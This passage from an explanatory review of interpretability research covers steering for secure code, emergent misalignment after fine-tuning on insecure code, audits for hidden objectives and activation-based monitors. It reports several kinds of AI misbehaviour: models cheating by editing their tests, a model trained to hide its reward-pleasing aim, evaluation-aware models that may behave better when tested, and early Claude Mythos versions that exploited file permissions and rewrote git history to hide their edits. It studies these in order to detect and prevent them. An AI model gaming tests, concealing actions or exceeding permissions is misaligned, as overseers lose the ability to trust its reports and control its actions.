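Steering raised the percentage in every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. It also increased the share of working programs by about 3 to 4 points in Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder. That share fell from 68.1% to 65.7% in CodeLlama and hardly changed in the other two models. To check that the direction mattered, the group also steered Llama 3.1 with random vectors of the same length, which had almost no effect.

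SafeCoder did about as well as steering in Mistral, but in CodeLlama it cut the share of working programs to 35%. Constrained decoding produced more programs that were both working and secure than steering did, and combining the two gave the best results in both models where the group tried it.

The security comment did badly partly because models often followed it with more comments instead of code. The comment is a weak form of prompting because these models were completing a file, while a chat model would treat the same words as an instruction.

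Static analysers miss many flaws, so a program that passes CodeQL and Sonar may still be vulnerable. A second benchmark, CWEval, tests security by running the code. Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure on this benchmark from 13.6% to 16.8% in Llama 3.1, from 16.8% to 20.1% in DeepSeek-Coder, and by one or two points in CodeLlama and Mistral. It did better than each of the alternatives used alone, but about four in five programs still failed.

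The security comment looks better when a model gets several attempts. With ten tries per task on CWEval, CodeLlama wrote at least one working and secure program for 51% of tasks with the comment and 42% with steering. The difference was similar for Mistral, while steering was slightly ahead for the other two models. A developer who already has good tests could generate ten programs and keep one that passes.

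Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered for security and correctness at the same time. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. They found attention heads (the parallel units of a model's attention step) related to code safety and steered them in two ways, one for security and one for correctness. Across five types of vulnerability, they report that this reduced the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9% and improved correctness by 7.5%, which was better than prompting and fine-tuning. Steering for both goals makes sense if their directions are nearly perpendicular, as Wendlinger and colleagues found in the same family of models.

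### Errors fixed and programs broken

Tahimic and Cheng steered a model with SAE features, but to make its code correct rather than secure. They chose the feature with the largest gap between how often it was active before correct programs and before incorrect ones. It was active 22 percentage points more often before correct programs. They then added 29 units of its direction at layer 16.

Steering fixed 4.04% of the programs that had been wrong and broke 14.66% of those that had been right. The counts are closer, at about 11 fixed and 17 broken, because Gemma got most of the exercises wrong without steering. Overall, the model solved fewer exercises with steering.

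The researchers suggest steering only when their other feature predicts an error. But at the threshold they used, that feature also flagged all but about 3 of the roughly 116 correct programs, so most of the damage from steering would remain.

It is also doubtful that the steering feature represents correctness. Its direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. When Tahimic and Cheng altered the model's weights to stop it writing this direction into the residual stream, 83.6% of the correct programs broke, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Without this direction, the model produced comments or nothing. The direction is therefore important for writing code, but removing a direction for starting a code block would have the same effect.

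Almost any disturbance to the model will make some wrong programs right. Removing the unrelated feature from the weights fixed 5.5% of the wrong programs, while steering with the chosen feature fixed 4%. The interventions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the 4% look less impressive.

Wendlinger and colleagues' concept vectors had better overall results, as the difference-of-means directions in *AxBench* did on everyday topics. The two code studies used different models, tasks and goals, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of direction is better. Wendlinger and colleagues report only totals, so a gain of three points could mean that steering fixed 3 programs in 100 and broke none, or that it fixed 13 and broke 10. A developer would want to know which, because a newly broken program may be one that people already rely on.

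None of these experiments measures how often steering an SAE feature makes a model write more secure code. In the one example from Claude 3 Sonnet, steering with the unsafe code feature made a program less secure.

### Why a flaw is easier to add than to remove

A secure program needs the right check in the right place, and there are more ways to get this wrong than right. For example, a program that unpacks an archive has to work out where each file would end up and check that the location is inside the permitted folder before writing the file. The program is vulnerable if it skips the check, checks the wrong path or checks too late.

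A steering vector is the same at every token. It can make the model more likely to write secure code in general, but it doesn't specify which check a particular program needs or where to put it, so the model has to work that out. To make code less safe, steering only has to disrupt one check, as when the unsafe code feature removed the "+ 1" from a memory request.

If this explanation is right, steering should help when the model knows a secure alternative but tends to choose the insecure one. In an example from Wendlinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had to save an order in a database. It pasted the user's text into the query when steered towards insecure code, and sent the values separately when steered towards secure code. Both versions are common in training data, so a general push towards security was enough.

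Steering should fail when the model doesn't know the necessary check. The results for individual weaknesses loosely fit this prediction. With steering, Llama 3.1 wrote secure code in about 9 of 10 attempts at tasks with a risk of SQL injection. It never did so at tasks with a risk of log injection, though nearly all of its programs for those tasks worked. Santos de Moura and colleagues had found log injection in code from almost every model they tested, which suggests that models rarely know the remedy. The steering study doesn't report the corresponding figures without steering, so we can't tell how much steering helped with SQL injection.

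Stronger steering should also stop helping at some point, because more of the same push adds no information. This is what happened in Llama 3.1:

| Steering strength | Secure, among programs that compiled | Working and secure, among all programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% | 49.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 48.4% |

At strength 3, more of the programs passed the static analysers, but fewer did so while also doing their job.

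In constrained decoding, a person supplies the missing information by writing down which words the secure version needs. Constrained decoding beat steering on CodeGuard+, a benchmark made by the same people who developed the decoding method, but did slightly worse on CWEval. Specific instructions seem to help most when someone has written them for the particular task.

The evidence is mixed on whether flaws are easier to add than to remove. Wendlinger and colleagues steered models that were choosing between two finished programs, and found it easier to push them towards the vulnerable one. The secure program was already in the prompt, so the difficulty of finding the right check can't explain this result. If the models usually chose the secure program without steering, there were more secure choices to change than vulnerable ones.

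When the models wrote code themselves, steering away from security lowered the share of secure programs by 6 to 8 percentage points in four of the six models, and steering towards it raised the share by 2 to 7 points in the same four. Among working programs alone, steering towards security had the larger effect, raising the share by an average of 3.9 points, while steering away lowered it by 2.7.

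## What do features show about models trained on insecure code?

Researchers can also make a model write vulnerable code by training it to do so, but this can change its behavior outside of coding too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a vulnerable program. They adapted the programs from the *Sleeper Agents* data, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. The group named this effect emergent misalignment.

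How often it occurs depends a lot on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the group's figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions the group had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code, but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write vulnerable code can't be the whole cause, because both models learned from nearly the same programs. The two datasets differed in what the conversations implied about the assistant's intentions.

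### Comparing a model before and after training

OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write thousands of questions on each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned. When a user asked a model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank.

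The group then used model diffing, which means comparing a model's internal activity before and after further training. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, the version of GPT-4o from before its chat training. The group expected the relevant concepts to have formed by then.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each feature's strength over the tokens.
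3. Rank the features by how much their average rose after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000 candidates.
4. Steer the original model with each candidate and have a grading model count the misaligned answers. For the most promising features, adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.
5. Keep the 10 features that control misalignment most strongly, and read the texts that activate them.

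The steering step is necessary because a feature can become more active for reasons unrelated to misalignment. For example, training on any code, safe or unsafe, might make features for code more active. The feature with the strongest effect ranked only tenth by its rise in activity.

### A toxic persona

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, in web text, and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without morals in chats. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others respond to sarcasm, satire or mocking descriptions of what not to do. None of the ten has a label about code or vulnerabilities.

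The group proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code reinforces any change that makes the insecure answers more likely, including strengthening a malicious character. This character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model does too. Nadaf applies the same reasoning to the security course, where the request gives a well-meaning assistant a reason to write vulnerable code, so training should strengthen a malicious character less.

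A model's written reasoning gives some support for this. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. Afterwards, its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona. The reward was only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples, and the group takes this as a sign that the misaligned behaviour was already easy to bring out in the model.

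Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting that direction from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective in one trained on bad legal advice. Some steered answers were incoherent or broke off abruptly.

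No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. The model trained on insecure code was less misaligned overall than the models trained on bad advice, but more inclined to talk about control or invading people's privacy.

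### An early warning, and what it missed

The rise in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because the group had used many of the same misaligned models to find the feature. Two further experiments tested the feature in models that looked well behaved.

In the first experiment, the group mixed good and bad training examples, keeping the total at 6,000. With code, the model became mildly misaligned only when 75% of the examples were insecure. With health advice, 25% was enough. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples (300) were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%.

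The other experiment used a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks, for example by changing the tests its code had to pass. This model also scored 0% on the 44 questions and had a more active toxic persona feature than a model that hadn't learned to cheat. Separate tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The feature was therefore more active in a model with real problems that the main test didn't detect.

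A developer would still need to know how large a rise should trigger an alarm. The model with 5% bad data may have been harmless. To set a threshold, someone would have to measure how much the feature rises in many ordinary training runs that turned out well.

The toxic persona feature is also a poor detector of vulnerable code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects, taken from the PrimeVul dataset, and the feature was barely active in the resulting model. The model gave some bad answers, but it also became incoherent, as did models trained on harmless human-written code. Once the group excluded versions that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. A monitor for this feature would probably have missed the possibility that training on PrimeVul teaches a model to write vulnerable code.

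A model can also lose the persona and still write insecure code. The group took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 secure programs, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure programs. On a broader set of tests, some other misbehaviour also stayed above its original level after retraining.

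### Why this was an easy audit

Wang and colleagues say the work made them more optimistic about SAEs, and that they progressed faster with features than with simpler methods. They also explain why this case was easier than most. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it occurred often, and a grading model could detect it. Betley and colleagues had supplied questions that triggered it. The fine-tuning was short, so an SAE trained on the original model still suited the fine-tuned one. The training data were narrow, so the misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model.

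A developer checking a commercial model would have few of these advantages, since months of training on many tasks legitimately change thousands of features. To test how much the procedure depended on knowing the problem in advance, the group repeated the ranking using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. Someone reading those 100 labels might well have noticed them, but the steering step would still have required a test for the misbehaviour.

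### From changes to causes

Model diffing requires two versions of a model, one with the problem and one without. It ranks features by how much they change between the two, which is only indirectly related to what they cause the model to do. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer.

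The estimate starts from the loss of an answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a likelier answer has a lower loss. A direct test of one feature would set the activation's component along that feature's direction to its average value, run the model and see how much the loss rises. With about two million features, this would take about two million runs. Latent attribution approximates all of them using the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss changes as each number in the activation changes. The model can compute the gradient for all features at once:

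attribution of feature i = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here g is the gradient at one token of the prompt, dᵢ is the feature's direction, a is the activation at that token and ā is the average activation over a wide range of prompts. The first part, −(g · dᵢ), measures how much more likely the answer would become if the activation moved further along the feature's direction. The second part measures how much further the activation extends along that direction than the average does. The attribution is high only if the feature can promote the answer and is unusually strong in this prompt.

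Suppose that for a malicious answer, g · dᵢ is −0.2 and the activation extends 3 units further than average along dᵢ. The attribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Setting the component back to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, which would cut the answer's probability to about 55% of what it was. Now suppose the activation extends 10 units further than average along the direction of a medical vocabulary feature, but g · dᵢ is 0 because the feature has no influence on whether the answer is malicious. The feature's attribution is 0, although it might rank first by activity.

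Many features make any fluent answer more likely, so the researchers also compute each feature's attribution for an acceptable answer to the same prompt and subtract it. If the first feature has an attribution of −0.3 for the acceptable answer, the difference is 0.9. A feature for writing in English would make both answers more likely by about the same amount, so its difference would be near zero. The researchers average these differences over the tokens of each prompt and over many pairs of answers.

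The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the current activation and the average one, which isn't always true. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore used the formula to shortlist features, then tested those features by steering.

The researchers started with a model that had learned to give bad health advice, not to write insecure code, and used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They compared the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution to the 100 with the largest differences in activity. The attribution group contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and its average effect was larger. Selecting features by attribution had the same advantage in a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

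Steering with one "provocative" feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement with users by 40%, in both cases more than any other feature on the shortlists. The feature promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and activates on heated political writing. This complicates the persona explanation, because being provocative is more a tone than a character. Misalignment and undesirable agreement may also share a cause, even though they look quite different.

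Latent attribution needs only one model, which is useful when a developer has no clean version to compare it with. It still needs examples of the bad behaviour alongside acceptable answers, so it helps explain known failures but not find new ones.

### The helpful persona

Training that makes a model misaligned also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published the same month, examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Many of those that best suppress misalignment respond to advice, explanations or answers to questions.

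The feature whose activation had fallen most is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant turn, and on web pages that explain things in a neutral, practical tone. Strengthening it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while incoherent answers stayed below 1%. Steering with any of the other features that restored good behaviour made the models less coherent.

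Subtracting these helpful features from the original GPT-4o had only a limited effect, so losing the helpful persona doesn't seem to be enough to make a model malicious, while strengthening a toxic one is. A developer who wants to repair a model, though, may do less damage by strengthening the helpful feature than by suppressing the harmful ones.

### Where the persona features come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. They then compared it with a copy trained on good answers to questions on the same subject, to exclude changes that come from the subject alone. All the models trained on harmful answers became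 misaligned, at rates of 17 to 35%.

The group read the labels of the features that had changed most and chose 126 to test. About a fifth caused misalignment when the group used them to steer the good models. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to jailbreaks demanding an evil assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same lists almost never caused misalignment. How much a feature's activation had risen didn't predict how well it steered, which is consistent with OpenAI's reason for moving to attribution.

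Steering also repaired many of the misaligned models, both by suppressing harmful features and by strengthening helpful ones. Steering one Llama feature for statements about being an assistant cut the rate of misaligned answers after medical training from 23% to under 2%. The models trained on security answers were harder to repair.

The group then asked which texts might have taught the models these personas. The models' pretraining data are secret, so the group measured the features on a million pages from an open collection of web text. The pages that activated the features most strongly included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

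If such pages taught the model its malicious personas, training on them again might bring the personas out. The group fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 pages for each of 23 features, and the matching feature became more active in 21 cases. For three of the features, the group also turned suitable pages into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human wording. Even then, no model became misaligned without also becoming incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

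New answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages caused much more misalignment. After training on them, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with less than 10% incoherence, compared with about 4% after training on answers written from random pages. The content of the pages evidently matters, but so does something about how a model writes answers. OpenAI's failure to misalign GPT-4o with human-written vulnerable code fits this pattern. Developers increasingly train models on text from other models, so they have reason to check such data especially carefully.

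These results don't establish that the villain stories created the features. To test that, someone would have to pretrain a model without such stories and see whether it still developed the features.

### Removing a persona during training

If training misaligns a model by strengthening a persona, blocking that persona during training should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf tried this on Qwen2.5 14B without using an SAE. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing them as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Repeating this in four subjects, including code, gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, that the subjects largely shared.

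Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. For a subspace with perpendicular directions u₁ to uₖ, each of length one, the calculation is:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · u₁)u₁ − … − (old activation · uₖ)uₖ

Removing the persona subspace reduced the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and almost all of them were still coherent.

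As a serious side effect, the intervention also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. A developer who had included bad data by mistake might welcome that. But it's unclear from this result whether the subspace represents misalignment in particular or a more general ability to play bad characters, which a novelist using the model might want.

The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already finished training on bad advice, misalignment fell by only about a third. Either the finished model could produce misaligned behavior without the subspace, or the intervention was weaker at that stage.

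A similar intervention can make misalignment worse. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed amount of a persona direction from its activations. The subtraction roughly doubled the share of misaligned answers.

| Intervention | Model | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it | Random directions instead |
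|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona subspace during training (Nadaf) | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subtract a fixed amount during training (Drake and Eberstadt) | Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5 to 19.4% |
| Remove the direction after training (Drake and Eberstadt) | Qwen2.5 32B | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |

The two studies used different questions and graders, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

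Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the bad advice is easiest to learn when the activation extends 2 units along the persona direction. If the researchers keep subtracting 4 units, training can still reach 2 by pushing the activation to 6. When they stop subtracting, the activation stays at 6, and the model is worse than if they had done nothing. If they instead remove the component along that direction completely, increasing it doesn't make the bad advice easier to learn, because the result is always zero.

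Other attempts to block the persona have failed differently. Nadaf cites a study that penalised the activity of misalignment features during training, but the misalignment returned when the model went through the data a second time.

### The fine-tuning method matters

Drake and Eberstadt also found that the same insecure code can have quite different effects depending on the training method. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. A LoRA's rank determines how many independent changes it can make to each part of the model, so a low-rank LoRA has less room to learn something new.

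When Qwen2.5 32B was trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code data, LoRA made 3.4% of its answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning made 0.3% misaligned, about the same as training on secure code. In a separate series of LoRA runs, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model tended to get better at writing insecure code.

The two researchers suggest that a low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing persona that happens to write bad code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without strengthening the persona. This explanation is consistent with the activations, which moved towards the persona direction under LoRA and away from it under full fine-tuning.

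However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model misaligned in about 22% of its answers. When trained on insecure code, the smaller Qwen models were misaligned in at most about 2% of answers at every LoRA rank. But insecure code did make GPT-4o misaligned in OpenAI's experiments, which Drake and Eberstadt also describe as full fine-tuning. A company adapting an open model is likely to use low-rank LoRA because it is cheaper, but these results don't show that full fine-tuning is safe.

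Even the contrast with the security course did not always replicate. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5 14B on both versions of the code, the insecure version led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational one to 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original finding. A more sensitive measurement did find a difference in the expected direction. The first training step on the insecure version pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than the same step on the educational version, by about 7% of the push that the two versions had in common.

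### Did anyone need a sparse autoencoder?

Several groups found directions that control emergent misalignment without using a sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Anna Soligo and others that used the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it reduced misalignment in several different models. Drake and Eberstadt used the same kind of direction, and Nadaf's subspace comes from a similar comparison.

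Simple directions have also reduced the misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt cite concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions during training and cut this misalignment about tenfold in a Qwen coding model. The directions came from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most.

None of these results directly compares features with simpler directions on the same model with side effects held equal. They do show that a developer who already has misaligned answers can find a useful direction without training an SAE on billions of tokens. The SAE helped by suggesting what the direction represents. A difference of averages gives one unnamed direction, while OpenAI's researchers could read labels and passages about villains, sarcasm and jailbreaks. Nadaf compared reckless and careful speakers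 without an SAE, but the comparison depended on the idea of looking for personas.

### Does the persona explanation hold?

Tests so far support the central claim that models contain directions for malicious characters or tones before fine-tuning on bad data, and that strengthening those directions is enough to cause broad misalignment. Researchers have shown this in GPT-4o and in open models from three families, with and without SAEs. Blocking the directions during training can prevent the misalignment, at least in one model.

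Several related persona directions seem to be involved, and which of them training strengthens depends on the data, the model and the method. A single evil persona that explains everything does not fit the evidence. Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions that emerged from training on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for activations varying much more in some directions than in others, they found a cosine similarity of only 0.27 between code and medicine, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. Nadaf found much more overlap between subjects, but measured it differently and without that correction.

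Removing the persona directions from a finished model also left about two thirds of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment and nearly half in Drake and Eberstadt's. The remaining misalignment may come from directions they didn't remove, or from changes unrelated to personas. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken a model's safety training. Nadaf found that on the first training step, even ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers, slightly more than insecure code did.

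## How do AI developers use features when they check their models?

OpenAI found its persona features in models it had deliberately trained badly, and suggested watching such features for early signs of problems. A developer preparing a commercial release doesn't know whether the model has a fault or what kind. After the release, the developer must also watch for misuse in millions of conversations. Companies now read activations for both jobs, but mostly with different tools. Anthropic uses SAE features to investigate models before release, while the activation-based detectors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built for live traffic are probes.

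### Audits and monitors

An audit is an investigation of one model, usually before release. Researchers have days or weeks to steer the model, compare it with earlier versions and read transcripts. Training an SAE is expensive, but the expense is easier to justify here because one SAE serves the whole investigation. The main difficulty is that researchers don't know what to look for, and a list of unusually active features can give them leads. A false lead wastes some of a researcher's time.

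A monitor checks every request or answer for a danger that the developer has already defined. It has to return a result almost instantly, it adds to the cost of every conversation, and its false alarms interrupt customers.

An error rate that is acceptable in an audit can make a detector unusable in a product. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, an audit of 10,000 transcripts produces about 100 false alarms, which people can read. A service with 10 million requests a day would get about 100,000 false alarms daily.

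### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, which tested whether an audit can find a fault that someone has hidden. The group trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models have dozens of odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

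The group then trained the model to satisfy most of these preferences. The model also satisfied others that the training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

Four teams who knew nothing about the model's training had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included SAE features, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed.

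Features could help connect a model's strange behavior to its cause. Some features that were active when the model showed one of its quirks were also active on the invented documents about reward models. An investigator who noticed this overlap would know to examine those documents.

But the game doesn't show how much the features added, because the successful teams also had the data, and searching the data without an SAE also worked well. The data also included documents describing the preferences the teams were looking for. If a model had picked up a tendency to write insecure code by accident, there might be no such document to find.

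### Does the model behave because it is being tested?

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of their safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, introduced methods from mechanistic interpretability into the company's evaluations. Researchers compared the model's internal activity at different stages of training. They also inhibited representations of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

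Evaluation awareness matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. The model in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment wrote secure or vulnerable code depending on the year. A model could respond to signs of an artificial test in a similar way, in which case a perfect score would be weak evidence of how it behaves for customers.

In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools for investigating behaviour. (An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.) Zvi's commentary on the card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result of a steering test in which inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially going along with harmful system prompts and helping with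 misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little.

Anthropic considered two explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse with real users than in tests. Alternatively, it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the steering removed a useful defence. Zvi says it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is true.

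The experiment shows that these representations affect behaviour. But the steering mainly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and had much less effect on awareness it did not put into words. The unsteered model's good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising tests more than the modest increases suggest.

### Features for hidden changes and risky code

The card most relevant to code is Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. According to an online guide to the card, hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, on a version that had already gone through some of its later training. The features include "unsafe/risky code patterns", "rootkit/backdoor", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The first two resemble the unsafe code and backdoor features that Templeton and colleagues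 found in Claude 3 Sonnet two years earlier. (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer.)

Anthropic used the SAE in two ways. The first was to monitor the model during reinforcement learning. It used pairs of texts, one with a concept and one without, to choose features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Then, as hugobowne's *Section 4b* describes, an automated pipeline periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those with feature activity above the 99th percentile. Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Opus 4.7.

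A percentile cut-off flags roughly the 1% of transcripts where a feature is most active, whether or not anything is wrong, so the number of flagged transcripts doesn't show how much misbehaviour there is. The cut-off is useful in an audit because it helps people choose which transcripts to read first. But a product that blocked the top 1% of requests would turn away thousands of innocent users.

Anthropic also looked at features in specific incidents. In the newsletter *Agentic AI*, Huang recounts three cases from the card in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one, the model found an exploit that let it edit files it had no permission to change. It then altered git, which records changes to a codebase, so that its edits wouldn't appear in the history.

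Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Huang thinks this confirms what the behaviour implied. This is useful evidence because a model might rewrite a git history for an ordinary reason, such as tidying up, and their activity makes that explanation less likely.

However, the feature's activity shows only that the model represented the idea of concealment while it acted. Steering would be a stronger test. If turning the feature down made the model leave the history unchanged, that would show the feature had a role in the concealment.

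The incidents were also rare, occurring in under 0.001% of interactions, or fewer than 10 in a million. Even if a feature ranked every incident in its top 1%, a person or another model would still have to read 10,000 interactions from every million to find them.

The Mythos Preview card also analyses overly aggressive actions, including the internal representations behind destructive ones. It describes a "dual role" for features about transgressive action. Such a feature could help cause a harmful act or help the model recognise the act as forbidden. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for harmful content contributed to a refusal. A developer who turned down every feature with a worrying name might therefore remove some of the model's safeguards.

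Readers have to take Anthropic's word for all the results in these cards. Outsiders can test how Claude behaves, but they can't check the features because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' activations or the SAEs. The company also chose which incidents to describe, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models are safe. But the cards also report attempted cover-ups and a possible weakness in Anthropic's own tests, which doesn't obviously serve that interest.

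### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor Anthropic deployed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, particularly attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The monitor's first stage uses a linear probe on the model's raw activations, without an SAE.

The probe reads every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from the small Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

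final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second model's score

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only sends exchanges to a second model for review. The group tested the system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic in the background. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. An earlier version of the system had refused 0.38%.

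These figures don't show how many of the 500 were real attacks. To measure protection, the group had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The traffic figures and the test results both come from the developer.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers takes care because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the start of a harmful exchange is often harmless. If two exchanges open with the same words and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. The group instead used a loss that gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. During training, the group also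 averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't raise an alarm.

The main attraction of probes is that they need little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the group calculates that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model, even a small one with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

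An SAE with a million features would lose most of this advantage. Computing the strengths of all its features on a 4,096-number activation takes about 8.2 billion operations per token, roughly as much as running the small model. A detector that needed only 20 features from a ReLU SAE could skip the others, but a TopK SAE keeps only the strongest features, so all of them have to be computed and compared. The probe also worked best when it used activations from all the layers, and doing the same with SAE features would require a separate SAE for each layer.

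The group found that the probe and the separate models tended to make different mistakes, so combining them helped. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate models did.

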